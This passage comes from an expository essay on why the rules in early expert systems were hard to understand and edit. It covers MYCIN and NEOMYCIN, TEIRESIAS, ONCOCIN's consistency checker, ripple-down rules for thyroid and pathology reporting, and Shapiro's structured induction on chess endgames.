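3. the meningitis is bacterial;
4. the patient is over 17;
5. the patient is an alcoholic.

The conclusion is that the organism may be *Diplococcus pneumoniae* (0.3) or *E. coli* (0.2).

The order of the five conditions determined the order in which MYCIN worked, even though "A and B" means the same as "B and A" in logic. MYCIN tested the conditions from top to bottom, and whenever it reached one that it had not settled, it applied other rules or prompted the doctor for the information.

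Condition 1 makes MYCIN determine what infection the patient has by trying every rule about the kind of infection, not just those for meningitis. Condition 3 does the same for the type of meningitis. Because condition 1 comes before condition 3, and both come before the organism, MYCIN works from the general disease to the specific cause. This is a sensible diagnostic strategy, but it is expressed only in the order of the lines. MYCIN has no record that bacterial meningitis is a kind of meningitis, or even that *Diplococcus* is a bacterium.

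Condition 2 restricts the rule to cases where the laboratory has not seen an organism in a culture. A companion rule covers the other cases and gives alcoholism less weight. Both rules follow the principle that circumstantial evidence still counts, but for less, when there is physical evidence. In *NEOMYCIN*, Clancey and Letsinger found that 40 such pairs of rules relied on this principle, but it was not stated anywhere. Changing it would have meant finding and editing up to 80 rules, about a fifth of the rule base.

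Condition 4, which requires the patient to be over 17, stops MYCIN from asking whether a child is an alcoholic. It looks like medical evidence, although being over 17 does not suggest *Diplococcus*. It works only because it comes before condition 5, the test for alcoholism. If an editor swapped the two, the rule would reach the same conclusions, but MYCIN would ask about alcoholism even when the patient was a child.

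Only condition 5 is evidence for the organism. If an editor moved it to the top because it was the most informative line, MYCIN would ask about alcohol before establishing that the patient had meningitis. Clancey and Letsinger print the same rule with conditions 2 and 3 swapped, and a reader cannot tell from the rule whether their order matters.

Elsewhere in MYCIN, the order of the rules had no meaning. When several rules bore on the same goal, MYCIN tried them in numerical order, which was the order in which people had entered them. A student would therefore have found no reasoning behind the sequence of questions in one consultation, which moved from neurosurgery to crowded living conditions, alcohol, infection in hospital and inflammation of the throat, skipping between possible organisms.

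### Strategy, structure and support

Clancey sorted the missing knowledge into three kinds. *Strategic knowledge* is a plan for ordering goals and hypotheses, such as settling the type of disease before looking for the organism. *Structural knowledge* consists of the classifications that connect a general plan to a particular subject. For example, a plan to consider common causes first requires a record of which causes of meningitis are common. *Support knowledge* is the justification for a rule. The justification for rule 535 is that alcoholics may inhale secretions that carry organisms from the mouth and throat to the lungs, and that their defences against infection are weak.

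Even the simplest rule can leave out its justification. One MYCIN rule barred the program from prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to patients under eight. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) recalled puzzling over this rule soon after he joined the project in 1975. He knew what all the words meant but could not see why the rule was correct. Children are not given the drug because it settles in developing bones and permanently blackens the teeth.

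The rule has one condition and one conclusion, so it puts almost no load on working memory, and anyone can simulate it. But without the reason, a reader cannot tell when to break it. A doctor who knows about tetracycline's effect on children's teeth may still prescribe it if the infection could kill the child. An editor also cannot judge whether eight is the right age without knowing the reason. (In his 1993 account, Clancey gives the age as seven.) Dividing the rule base into modules would not help, because the rule base never contained the reason.

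Other rules were hard to read because they contained too much detail and no summary. The rule for protein in the spinal fluid has five ranges of values, each with its own weights for and against several types of infection, which makes nearly twenty numbers. The expert's simpler version was that a value below 40 suggests a virus and a value above 100 suggests bacteria, fungi or tuberculosis. A newcomer saw the full table instead of this single chunk, and Clancey expected any doctor new to MYCIN to need an explanation before changing the rule.

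Writing down the reasons behind the rules is hard. When Clancey asked doctors to justify rules they followed, they often could not, or answered so slowly and tentatively that they were clearly not reporting steps they normally went through. Explanations also have no natural end, and the explanation of the tetracycline rule soon reaches the theory of chemical bonds. Replacing the rules with chains of cause and effect would not have worked well, because a doctor can rarely confirm each step by which an organism reached the brain. Clancey concluded that a program needed both the shortcut rules and the reasons behind them.

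### NEOMYCIN: separating the strategy

Clancey and Letsinger reorganised and extended MYCIN to make NEOMYCIN, putting the diagnostic strategy into general rules that name no disease. One of these, in paraphrase, is that if two hypotheses differ in some feature of the disease process, the program should ask a question that distinguishes them. Another is to pursue any unusual causes of the current hypothesis. The program looks up those causes in a separate hierarchy of diseases, in which meningitis is a kind of infection and has acute and chronic forms.

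The contents of rule 535 therefore end up in several places. The order of investigation moves to the general strategy, the link between age and alcoholism becomes a separate "screening" rule, and general rules for weighing evidence replace the 40 pairs. Only the association between alcoholism and the organism remains. An editor can change that association without affecting the order of questions, or change the strategy for all diseases at once. Digital later did something similar for XCON, using RIME's declared rule roles.

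The separation was incomplete. Clancey acknowledged that the order of some general rules still encoded an unstated strategy of considering alternatives at the same level of the hierarchy before more specific ones.

There is little evidence that people understood NEOMYCIN better than MYCIN or edited it more safely. Clancey and Letsinger demonstrated a reduced version, with only one or two rules for most hypotheses, on one simple case. Hasling and Clancey, in *Strategic Explanations for a Diagnostic Consultation System*, showed that NEOMYCIN could explain the plan behind its questions, which MYCIN could not. Clancey also reused the diagnostic procedure in other subjects, so it was separate from the medical knowledge. But the developers did these demonstrations themselves, and none compared how well people understood or edited the two systems. In 1985, Clancey's *Heuristic Classification* still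 described better programs for teaching, explanation and acquiring knowledge as "yet to be delivered".

Reorganising the original rules gave better evidence that they were hard to understand, because it took many hours of consultation with the people who had written them. Clancey also found that the meaning of one intermediate concept, "significance", had widened to cover both evidence of infection and cultures free of contamination, much as "bulky" did in the courier's rules. He thought at first that a more principled representation would prevent this, but by 1993 he considered it an unavoidable part of changing any representation.

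### TEIRESIAS and the missing rule

The MYCIN team had to qualify its assumption that an expert could write a new rule without looking at the old ones. *Knowledge Engineering*, a retrospective chapter on the project, reports that some experts needed to see similar rules, mainly to judge how strong a new one should be. Sometimes they also had to understand how the program would use the new rule.

Davis built TEIRESIAS to help with this. *Interactive Transfer of Expertise* (Davis, 1979) gives an example in which MYCIN has named two organisms. The expert objects that one of them, *Pseudomonas*, is wrong and that two others are missing. TEIRESIAS traces *Pseudomonas* to rule 184, which applied only because the organism's category was unknown. The expert replies that the category should have been Enterobacteriaceae. TEIRESIAS then shows the rules that could have established this and marks the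 condition on which each one failed. The expert says they are all correct, so a rule must be missing.

The expert types in a rule with conditions about the infection and the site of the culture. TEIRESIAS compares it with a "rule model", a statistical summary of the existing rules on the same topic, and reports that rules with those two conditions usually also have one about where the organism entered the body. The expert agrees to add that condition, and TEIRESIAS fills in the gut, which is the entry site in this patient's case. The finished rule has the same three conditions as the bacteroides rule quoted near the start.

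TEIRESIAS then runs the case again, and all three errors are gone. The new rule mentions none of the three organisms, but it establishes the category, which blocks rule 184 and lets another rule identify the two missing organisms. The same kind of rule interaction that caused problems for the courier's manager helped here.

The tool is good at finding the rule responsible for an output, and it tests an edit on the current case, but it does not show how the edit affects other patients. Davis wrote that he had considered that problem only briefly. The team dealt with it separately by running a library of old cases overnight and recording any changes in the advice. This method catches a side effect only if it appears in one of the stored cases.

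The demonstration was also easy, because Davis had created the fault by deleting a single rule. The summary that prompted the extra condition came from only six rules. Davis warned that if the existing rules were a poor guide, the program might "continue stubbornly down the wrong path". The infectious disease specialists never routinely used the whole of TEIRESIAS, though much of it went into EMYCIN, a general version of MYCIN for other subjects.

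### Checking every combination

Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe (1982), in *Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based System*, took a different approach that needed no test cases. Their checker was for ONCOCIN, a program that advised on cancer treatment. It gathered all the rules that set the same value in the same context, listed every combination of their conditions, and looked for four faults:

- conflict, where two rules give different results for the same combination;
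- redundancy, where two rules give the same result;
- subsumption, where one rule repeats another with extra conditions;
- a missing rule, where no rule covers a combination.

The dose of one drug depended on three conditions, which gave eight combinations. The checker found one conflict, one redundant pair and two combinations with no rule.

The checker inspects the whole model, one conclusion at a time. While the developers were building ONCOCIN, it found rules that the cancer specialist had overlooked. Suwa and colleagues also report, without having measured it, that experts and programmers found the checker's tables much easier to interpret than individual rules.

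A person still had to judge the results. Some of the "missing" rules were for impossible patients, such as pregnant men. The method also suited ONCOCIN better than MYCIN, because ONCOCIN's rules reached definite conclusions. When rules add up weights of evidence, an overlap may mistakenly count the same evidence twice, or may be what the expert intended.

Applied to the courier's first four rules, the checker would have found the conflicting routes and the missing rule for ordinary light parcels. It would have helped much less with rule 5. Because rule 5 concludes "bulky", the checker would have compared it with rule 1 and reported that the two overlap for parcels that are both long and heavy. But the checker examines each conclusion separately, so it can miss effects that pass from one conclusion to the next.

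### Recording the design decisions

These editing tools could not supply a reason that nobody had entered. Neches, Swartout and Moore (1985), in *Enhanced Maintenance and Explanation of Expert Systems Through Explicit Models of Their Development*, proposed capturing the reasons before the working program existed. In their Explainable Expert Systems approach, developers record facts about a subject separately from general methods for solving problems. A separate program combines the two to produce the expert system and records its design decisions.

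For tetracycline, for example, the developers would enter the fact that the drug discolours growing teeth, the ages at which teeth grow, and the general method of avoiding drugs with lasting harmful effects unless the illness is worse. The program would derive the age rule from these and record how it did so. A reader could then ask for the reason behind the rule, and an editor could correct the method once and regenerate the affected rules. This helps with explaining an output and predicting the effect of an edit. However, somebody has to state the facts and methods fully enough for a program to derive rules from them, and Clancey's doctors had struggled to state even the reasons for single rules.

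TEIRESIAS required the expert only to say briefly why he had added a rule, and stored the answer with his name, the date and the patient. In Davis's example, the expert wrote that MYCIN had failed to work out the category, which had let rule 184 misidentify the organism. A later editor can see which mistake the rule was meant to fix and can run the same patient again, but will not learn why entry through the gut points to Enterobacteriaceae. Clancey came to think that a record of what was wrong with the previous version was more useful than an objective proof that a rule was right. His position is close to Paul Compton's view that experts justify their conclusions in the context of a particular case.

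## Ripple-down rules: editing without reading the whole rule base

Compton formed his view of expertise while helping to maintain GARVAN-ES1, an expert system at the Garvan Institute of Medical Research in Sydney. The program read thyroid test results and added a comment for the patient's doctor, for example that the hormone levels suggested an overactive thyroid. It went into routine use in 1984 and produced about 6,000 comments a year. Gaines and Compton report in *Induction of Ripple-Down Rules Applied to Modeling Large Databases* that the system grew to about 650 rules covering 60 diagnoses and became difficult to maintain. Compton and his colleagues responded with ripple-down rules, a method in which an expert corrects a mistake by adding an exception, without reading the rest of the rule base.

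### One rule after years of repairs

Menzies (1996), in *Assessing Responses to Situated Cognition*, describes how GARVAN-ES1's rules began as simple, separate statements and became complicated and confusing. His example, a rule after three years of maintenance, comes from *Maintaining an Expert System* (Compton et al., 1989).

*Thyroid Hormone Rules* (1989), a rule file whose tests and diagnoses match GARVAN-ES1's, shows what such a rule could look like. Its rule 22310 concludes that high thyroid hormone is consistent with an overactive thyroid. Two of the tests it uses are T3, which measures one of the thyroid's hormones, and TSH, which measures the hormone that stimulates the thyroid. In paraphrase, a patient has to fit one of four patterns:

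1. Thyroid hormone is very high, there is no TSH result, T3 is missing or slightly low, and the notes mention none of seven conditions and treatments.
2. Thyroid hormone is high, there is no T3 result, TSH is missing or low, and the notes mention an overactive thyroid or drugs for one.
3. Thyroid hormone is very high, TSH is low and there is no T3 result.
4. Thyroid hormone is high or borderline, TSH is low and there is no T3 result.

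Patterns 2 to 4 also exclude patients who take or might be taking thyroxine, and those who have a tumour or have had thyroid surgery. A further condition about two other tests applies to all four patterns. The rule uses 17 different names, five of which are intermediate concepts for hormone patterns.

"Very high" is one of these concepts, and on one test it means a result above 170. If a doctor lowers that threshold to 160, some patients with results between 160 and 170 will get a comment about an overactive thyroid instead of one saying their hormone is raised. The doctor may want that, but at least nine other rules also use "very high", and each could change the comments for other patients.

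The maintainers had evidently lost track of parts of the file. Someone marked five rules "possibly wrong see ken", a note that is useful only if Ken is available. Another rule has a clause that can never be true because it requires the same test result to be both missing and normal. Its author probably meant some other test. A different rule covers the same patients, so the mistake does no harm and nobody could have found it by checking the comments the program produces. Menzies cites a survey that found many logical faults in five expert systems in use, which apparently still worked because everyday cases never reached the faulty logic.

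According to Menzies's *Knowledge maintenance* (1999), Compton also found that there was always one more essential repair to make. The laboratory equipment behind the program did not change during the project, so in his 1996 paper Menzies took the continuing repairs as evidence that expertise is never complete.

But some of the repeated repairs may have come from changes in patients and procedures rather than gaps in what the experts had said. Gaines and Compton divided 43,472 thyroid cases from 1979 to 1990 into eight successive sets and had a program learn rules from each. The rules from the first set were wrong on 4.3 per cent of the second set and about 12 per cent of the last. The data shifted most in 1984, when new hospital procedures came in. Later data were steadier, though rules from the fifth set were still wrong on about 4 per cent of each later set.

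### Exceptions in place of rewrites

Compton writes in his summary, *Ripple Down Rules*, that the reasons experts give for a conclusion do not explain how they reached it. Researchers call his emphasis on the context of each case the situated view of expertise. Richards (2009), in *Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research*, traces this view to doctors at the Garvan Institute, who would look at a case, make a recommendation and point to a few features only if asked.

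Menzies cites a study by Shaw in which geologists built rule bases and reviewed them twelve weeks later. One expert understood only about three-fifths of what she had written. This fits the situated view, although ordinary forgetting would also explain it.

Ripple-down rules ask the expert only for the kind of reason that experts give readily:

1. The program applies its rules to a new case, and the expert checks the conclusion.
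2. If it is wrong, the expert enters the right one. The program finds the rule responsible and displays its stored case, the case that led someone to write that rule. (The literature calls this a "cornerstone case".)
3. The expert picks at least one feature that separates the new case from the stored one.
4. The program turns that feature into a new rule, attaches it at the point where the error arose, and stores the new case with it.

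In the purest form of the method, nobody ever changes or deletes an old rule.

Richards illustrates this with animals. The rule base starts with only a default, "no conclusion". The first case is a frog, which croaks and reproduces in water, and the expert writes "if it croaks, it is a frog". The second is a leopard, which has black spots, growls and suckles its young. The frog rule does not apply, so the expert adds "if it has black spots, it is a leopard", which the program tries when the frog rule fails.

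Then comes a toad, which croaks, has black spots and short back legs, and reproduces in water. The program concludes that it is a frog and displays the stored frog. Croaking cannot separate the two animals, but short back legs can, so suppose the expert chooses those. The toad rule becomes an exception to the frog rule, and the program tries it only when the frog rule applies. After a tiger and a panther, the tree has five rules besides the default:

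| Rule | When the program tries it | Condition | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | first | croaks | frog |
| 2 | if rule 1 fails | black spots | leopard |
| 3 | if rule 1 applies | short back legs | toad |
| 4 | if rule 2 fails | stripes | tiger |
| 5 | if rule 2 applies | black | panther |

The conclusion comes from the last rule that applied. The program does not classify the toad as a leopard, despite its black spots, because it never tries the leopard rule on an animal that croaks.

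Gaines and Compton explain that this protects earlier results because a new rule can change the conclusion only for cases that previously got their conclusion from one particular rule. This would have helped the courier's manager. Suppose the courier's tree sends parcels over 20 kg by road and, if that rule fails, sends medicine by air. A curtain rail fits neither rule and gets no route, so the manager's exception, "if over 120 cm, then road", goes after both. The manager can add it without considering medicine, because the 8 kg box of medicine still matches the medicine rule first and goes by air.

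### What the stored case leaves open

The guarantee does not cover everything the new rule will do. In another of Gaines and Compton's examples, a woman has low thyroid hormones and a high TSH. The tree gives diagnosis 11, but the right answer is diagnosis 15. According to *Thyroid Hormone Rules*, diagnosis 11 is an underactive thyroid, and 15 is the possibility of an underactive thyroid together with some other illness.

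The program compares her 32 attributes with those of the stored patient. Gaines and Compton list three relevant differences: she is ill, she is outside the usual childbearing ages, and her TSH is only slightly high. The expert chooses the illness, so the new exception is "if sick, then diagnosis 15". This single condition correctly separates the two patients.

In *Thyroid Hormone Rules*, however, diagnosis 15 requires both the illness and a slightly high TSH. A sick patient with the same low hormones but a TSH well above normal gets diagnosis 11. The new exception would give that patient diagnosis 15, and the expert could not have foreseen this from the two cases on the screen. This is a mistake by the standard of the older rules, but nobody will see it until such a patient arrives. The expert can then add another exception.

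### Several conclusions for one case

A laboratory report may need more than one comment, but this kind of tree gives each case only one. In 1995 Kang, Compton and Preston described multiple-classification ripple-down rules, which have exceptions but no branches to follow when a rule does not apply. The program tries every top-level rule, then the exceptions to each one that applies, and reports the last rule that applied on each path.

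In the newer version, separate rules can conclude that the same animal is a leopard and a mammal. In Richards's example, eight rules give both the species and the broader type for all five animals. If an expert had started with the five rules in the table and later wanted the type as well, the single-conclusion tree would have needed an exception with a double conclusion for each rule, making ten. The advantage depends on when the expert decides to ask for the type. If the expert had wanted both from the start, the single-conclusion tree would have needed five rules and the newer version six.

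Some corrections also take more work in the newer version. A toad croaks and has black spots, so the program now concludes that it is both a frog and a leopard, and the expert has to correct both conclusions. One way to do this is to add a "stopping rule", an exception that cancels a conclusion without replacing it. Commercial versions let the expert write the correction once and then add it wherever else the same error would arise.

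A new top-level rule could apply to any stored case, so the program has to check it against all of them, but the expert does not have to read them all. The program displays one stored case that satisfies the rule, and the expert finds a condition that excludes it. If other stored cases still satisfy the rule, the program displays another. Compton, Preston and colleagues report in *Knowledge based systems that have some idea of their limits* that experts usually make the rule precise enough after seeing two or three cases.

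This division of labour suits the limits of working memory because the program searches the whole store and the expert compares just two cases at a time. Early versions also listed all the differences between the cases, but Richards reports that the lists grew too long for experts to review, and many later systems dropped them.

### Ten rules an hour

Compton's group rebuilt GARVAN-ES1 as a ripple-down tree of about 550 rules. Gaines and Compton report that the rate of adding rules rose from about two a day to ten an hour. At those rates, the old system's 650 rules would take 325 working days to add, and the new system's 550 would take 55 hours.

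The method probably deserves only part of the credit. The new rules were much simpler, with 1.3 conditions each on average, so each rule took less work. The group was also building the system for the second time, with thousands of thyroid cases already on file. The rebuilt rules were reasonably accurate. In one test they got 2.8 per cent of 1,514 cases wrong, about the same as decision rules that a program had learned from the data.

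PEIRS, at St Vincent's Hospital in Sydney, was a better test because it was a new system in daily use. *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules*, an undated book appendix, dates its routine use to 1991–1995, though Richards puts its development at around 1989 or 1990. PEIRS commented on chemical pathology reports, which could include any of 200 measurements. A trainee pathologist built it, expanding it from about 200 rules before it went into use to about 2,000 by the end. The laboratory issued some 500 reports a day. PEIRS commented on about 100 of them, and a pathologist checked its comments.

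PEIRS went out of use because a new hospital computer system could not exchange cases with it, not because its rules had become unmanageable. Its sponsors had never expected to finish it. Menzies reports that they budgeted for permanent maintenance and planned for an expert to review the output every day.

Some of the PEIRS group then founded Pacific Knowledge Systems, which sells the method to laboratories. In 2006, Compton and colleagues reported that one laboratory had added over 16,000 rules in 29 months while the system interpreted more than six million cases. That is about 550 rules a month, as many as the rebuilt GARVAN-ES1 had in total. In a separate record, *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules* gives a similar figure for the company's largest single rule base, about 16,000 rules, which users added over a period of years.

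The main claim for ripple-down rules is that editing does not slow down as the rule base grows. Richards, drawing on the 2006 paper, says that adding a rule takes an expert about a minute, even when there are already thousands of rules. Another rule base grew to 3,000 rules over eight years. Its users spent about 28 hours adding rules in the first year and about ten hours or less in each later year, or roughly two minutes a rule. By contrast, XCON's maintainers, who changed about half its rules every year, found that changes kept getting harder.

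However, these times cover only the writing of a rule. *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules* explains that this is quick because the pathologist has already noticed the feature that matters and only has to select it. Pathologists spot wrong comments and decide what is wrong with them as part of their ordinary work. Compton also has a small shareholding in the company, and many of the appendix's figures on current use come from its website. The long record of use is still good evidence that pathologists can keep adding rules without a programmer, because laboratories would be unlikely to pay for a tool their staff could not use.

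Another weakness of the comparison with XCON is that the comments on a laboratory report are mostly independent of one another, whereas XCON's choice of a cabinet affected where everything else could go. Compton, Preston and colleagues noted that when parts of an answer depend on each other, a program usually has to store intermediate results and apply its rules again. They suspected that such cycles were a major source of maintenance problems. They proposed a way to extend ripple-down rules to configuration and were still testing it. Researchers have since built prototypes, but the records from hospitals don't show that the method would have made XCON easy to edit.

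### Repetition and the order of cases

An expert who sees one mistake at a time cannot know whether a single broader rule would fix several. Gaines and Compton measured the effect of this by giving 9,514 GARVAN cases to Induct, a learning program that could consult all the cases before choosing each rule. Induct reproduced every diagnosis with 174 ripple-down rules, while the tree that people had built used about 550. The gap in total conditions was smaller, 478 against 731, because Induct's rules had more conditions on average.

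They suggest using such a program to compress a mature tree. It could not fully replace the expert, because experts also introduce new attributes, which a program that learns from a fixed table cannot do.

The order in which cases arrive also affects the result. Suppose the toad had come before the frog, and the expert had written "if it croaks, it is a toad". The frog would then have needed an exception, perhaps "if it has no black spots, it is a frog". Both trees classify the original frog and toad correctly, but a spotted frog with long legs is a frog in the tree that started with the frog and a toad in the other. A reader who sees only the second tree cannot tell that this answer depends on which case came first.

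To test how much these problems matter, researchers replaced the human expert with a simulated one, a rule base that a learning program had derived from a set of cases. They then ran a large collection of cases through a ripple-down system, and whenever it made an error, they took the conditions for a new rule from the simulated expert. Compton, Preston and colleagues say that such studies produced rule bases at least as compact and accurate as those from direct machine learning, even though the cases arrived in random order.

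That answers the objection about order better than the one about repetition. A simulated expert whose knowledge comes from a whole set of cases already has some of the overview that a person lacks, and it never has to understand a screen full of attributes. When people did the work, they needed three times as many rules as Induct. The simulated tests on thyroid data also used cases from a period when the data seemed stable, and they treated GARVAN-ES1's own output as the correct answers. They therefore measured how well the method could reproduce an old system, and could not show how well it handles changing medical practice.

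### Errors that nobody has noticed

The method depends on someone noticing a wrong conclusion. A pathologist checked the comments from PEIRS, but *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules* reports that the company's customers now issue over 80 per cent of their patient-specific reports without human validation. Laboratories can choose how much to check each kind of report. An error in an unchecked report will lead to a new exception only if somebody complains.

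Compton, Preston and colleagues tried to have the program flag cases that needed checking. For each path through the rules, it recorded every attribute's values in past cases and issued a warning when a new case had a value outside that record. In the thyroid example, the only patient on the path to "sick" had a slightly high TSH. The program would flag the first sick patient with a much higher TSH because that value would be new to the path.

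In an earlier trial, researchers rebuilt 600 rules of a medical system by hand with these warnings on. The program warned them about every error, but it also gave unnecessary warnings in about 40 per cent of cases. In the larger tests with simulated experts, it caught many errors but not all. One reason is that it checked each attribute separately. If a path has already handled men and pregnant women, a pregnant man has no new value for either sex or pregnancy, so the program gives no warning.

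An expert's general knowledge can also prevent errors on cases that nobody has seen. *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules* describes an IBM project to clean up Indian street addresses. Ripple-down rules did about as well as three other methods on addresses from the area that supplied the training data, and much better on addresses from all over India. This was presumably because the rule writers understood what an address should look like. The project had adapted the method, though, by adding dictionaries and some initial rules that did not come from cases.

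### Seeing the whole tree

A doctor cannot tell from any of this when the system as a whole will report an underactive thyroid. Several rules may give that conclusion, and each depends on conditions that are not written in it. The panther rule in the table has one written condition, "black", but its full condition is "does not croak, has black spots and is black". These unwritten conditions accumulate along a chain of failed rules, as they do in a long decision list. Because nobody deletes old rules, a reader also finds rules that later exceptions have wholly or partly cancelled.

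Richards lists software tools that display the tree, trace a case through it and find all the rules with a given conclusion. She also used formal concept analysis, a mathematical method, to generate a hierarchy of concepts from a finished rule base, and Gaines later tried exception graphs on chess. An expert can inspect what these tools and methods produce, but still has to judge whether the rules' combined behaviour is right.

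Intermediate concepts might make a tree easier to survey. The courier's tree no longer contains the word "bulky", so if the company also charges extra for bulky parcels, the manager has to add the 120 cm limit a second time. Beydoun and Hoffmann restored such concepts in nested ripple-down rules, where each concept has its own small tree and other trees can use it as a condition. But they found that changing one concept made it hard to keep the whole rule base consistent. Richards adds that the expert again has to keep the relations between concepts in mind instead of following a single path.

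## Board games: correct rules that people could not use

XCON's maintainers and the thyroid experts worked with incomplete rules and changing facts, so it is hard to tell how much of their trouble came from the form of the rules. Chess endgames avoid most of these complications. The laws of chess don't change, and when only three or four pieces are left, a computer can list every legal position and work out the correct result for each. Researchers can therefore check a rule base against every possible case. Some of the rule bases they built were completely correct, but chess players still could not follow them.

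### The human window

Donald Michie, an artificial intelligence researcher in Edinburgh, gave the name "human window" to the range of descriptions that a person can use because they need neither too much storage nor too much calculation. A chess player can look up a result in a table of 200,000 positions with almost no calculation, but nobody can memorise the table. The laws of chess take up only a page or two, but a player who knew nothing else would have to search for the result each time. Shapiro (1983), in *The Role of Structured Induction in Expert Systems*, puts the longest wins in one small endgame at 38 half-moves, with at least eight choices at each. A plain search could therefore visit more than 8³⁸ positions, a number with 35 digits.

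Alen Shapiro, who worked with Michie, wanted rules that were "brain-compatible", meaning that a person could understand them and apply them mentally to any position. He illustrates why this matters with a strip mill at the Hoogovens steelworks, where output fell abruptly in 1975 after the company installed a highly automated control system. An 18-month study found that the operators did not fully understand how the control programs worked. They intervened late, only when something was plainly going wrong, and output dropped below that of plants with traditional controls.

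A small rule base can still be too hard for people to understand. In 1977 Don Beal wrote a table of rules that decided every position with king and pawn against king. It had only 48 rules, a fifth as many as XCON's first prototype. The table was correct and very fast, but Shapiro describes it as completely opaque to anyone who inspected it.

Other researchers had a program learn the rules. Ross Quinlan's ID3 builds a decision tree from a list of cases, each with its attributes and the right answer. It picks the attribute that best separates the answers, groups the cases by their values for that attribute, and repeats this within each group until every group has a single answer. Quinlan applied ID3 to chess endgames, using attributes that people had carefully chosen, but chess experts found the trees too complex to understand, as Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) recount in *Beneficial and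 Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*. ID3 chooses each attribute for its statistical usefulness, so consecutive attributes on a branch may have no connection in a player's mind.

### Splitting an endgame

Shapiro's main experiment was on an endgame in which White has a king and a pawn, and Black has a king and a rook. The pawn is on a7, one step from becoming a queen. The task is to judge whether White, who moves next, can win. White wins 129,825 of the 209,718 legal positions. None of the five endgame books Shapiro consulted covered this endgame, and the chess masters he asked did not think anyone could ever write down how to judge it.

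His method, structured induction, works down from the whole problem and then back up:

1. The expert names the features that decide the result.
2. If a programmer can write a test for a feature in about a screenful of code, the feature becomes a basic attribute. If not, it becomes a sub-problem, and the expert splits it again.
3. Starting with the lowest sub-problems, the expert supplies example positions with the right answers. ID3 learns a small tree for each, and the expert corrects its mistakes with further examples.
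4. The finished tree gets a name, and the level above uses its answer as a single attribute.

The named trees are intermediate concepts, like "bulky" in the courier's rules. Michie's *Problem Decomposition and the Learning of Skills* describes how the interviewer found the features. The interviewer showed the expert a position, asked what he needed to know to judge it, and repeated this with other positions until no new features came up. The expert could not explain how he combined the answers, so ID3 was used for that step. Ripple-down rules also rely on experts' ability to name relevant features, since experts have to give only the features that matter in a particular case.

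No tree could use more than seven attributes. When the double-attack problem broke this limit, Shapiro split it in two. One basic attribute also grew to 55 lines of code, so he turned it into a sub-problem. The new version was slightly longer, at 61 lines, but none of its five parts was longer than 21. The finished rule base had nine trees on four levels:

| Question the tree answers | Level | Attributes used | Nodes | Positions that reach it | "Yes" answers |
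|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does White win? | 1 | 5 | 11 | 209,718 | 129,825 |
| Can Black usefully delay the promotion? | 2 | 5 | 11 | 188,327 | 43,663 |
| Does Black have a delayed skewer? | 2 | 6 | 13 | 108,535 | 101 |
| Is there a delay because Black threatens checkmate? | 3 | 5 | 11 | 188,327 | 821 |
| Is there a delay because the white king is on the promotion square? | 3 | 4 | 9 | 187,506 | 3,152 |
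| Is there a delay because the white king is in check? | 3 | 7 | 15 | 184,354 | 32,698 |
| Is there a delay because of a double attack? | 3 | 6 | 14 | 151,656 | 6,962 |
| Does the double attack work? | 4 | 6 | 13 | 6,584 | 6,094 |
| Can Black soon attack the promotion square? | 4 | 5 | 11 | 30,714 | 27,677 |

(A node is either a question or an answer. In a skewer, the rook attacks the king, which has to move and expose the piece behind it.)

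Suppose the white king is on g8 and the pawn on a7, with the black king on c7 and the rook on d4. The first test in the top tree is whether White can safely capture the rook. White cannot, so the next test is whether Black has a useful delay, which leads to the second tree. Black is not threatening checkmate, and the white king is neither on the promotion square nor in check, so the remaining possibility is a double attack. The double attack works because the white king is on the edge of the board, the black king is not in the rook's way, the new queen would not attack the black king, and the black king guards d8, the square the rook needs. Black therefore has a delay, and White does not win.

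The moves confirm this. White promotes the pawn on a8, and Black's rook moves to d8, where it attacks both the white king and the new queen. If the queen takes the rook, the black king takes the queen, and if the white king moves away, the rook takes the queen.

This case needed eight questions from six of the nine trees. Each is easy for a chess player, but when the reader reaches d8, three larger questions are still open: whether there is a double attack, whether that gives Black a delay, and whether White wins. Shapiro noticed this problem in the program's explanations, which followed the same order. He drafted two other versions that began with the facts and ended with the verdict. Danny Kopec, a chess master and former Scottish champion, preferred the shorter one, which left out the tests that had not affected the result.

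### More nodes, fewer at a time

The nine trees have 108 nodes in total. Shapiro also had ID3 learn the whole endgame from the same basic attributes without splitting the problem. He made 50 such trees, all completely correct. They averaged 95.6 nodes, and the smallest had 82, so splitting the problem made the description slightly larger. Billa and colleagues used tree size as a stand-in for simulatability, and by that measure the unsplit version should be easier to read.

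Michie thought the opposite, calling the unsplit tree "an end-game theory for Martians" and useless to people. His view is plausible because the split reduces how much a reader has to consider at once. The largest of the nine trees has only seven questions, and each tree works like a short decision list, in which every question either settles the matter or leads to the next. The names also help, since a player already knows what it means for a king to be in check.

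Some of the difficulty moved into the code for the attributes, which the node count doesn't include. The trees use 36 basic attributes that average about 15 program statements each, or about 540 in all. A chess player can take "the rook can be captured safely" as one chunk, but a maintainer who suspects that this test is wrong has to read its code. Shapiro prints one short attribute to show how hard that can be.

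The best evidence that people understood the split version is how quickly they repaired it. Shapiro and two students, none of them an expert player, built the first version in about four person-weeks. It misclassified 1,918 positions. After Kopec supplied three more batches of examples, 15 errors remained. Only then did the researchers have a complete table of results to check against. They corrected all 15 errors in less than two hours, helped by a printout of the questions the program had used to classify each faulty position. Shapiro says that similarly subtle errors had previously taken about twenty times as long.

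This shows that people could find the responsible rule and edit it without harming the rest, which few of the other cases show so clearly. But these people had built the system, and part of the gain in speed came from the printed questions. Michie reports that endgame specialists who questioned the finished system felt they were dealing with a mind that knew the endgame better than they did. Their reaction is better evidence of respect for the system than of learning from it. Nobody gave the split and unsplit trees to comparable readers and measured how well they could use them.

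Shapiro's thesis also contains an accidental test of how well people can inspect such rules, because it ends with an English manual for the endgame that he translated by hand from the program, and the manual has mistakes. According to the tree for the last question in the table, Black can soon attack the promotion square if the black king is out of the rook's way and any one of four other conditions holds. The manual joins all five conditions with "and", even though one puts the black king on the a-file and another puts it on the eighth rank, so both can hold only if the king is in the corner. The manual also omits stalemate from the top rule, where stalemate decides 48 positions. Every line reads naturally, and a reader would probably find these mistakes only by comparing the manual with the trees.

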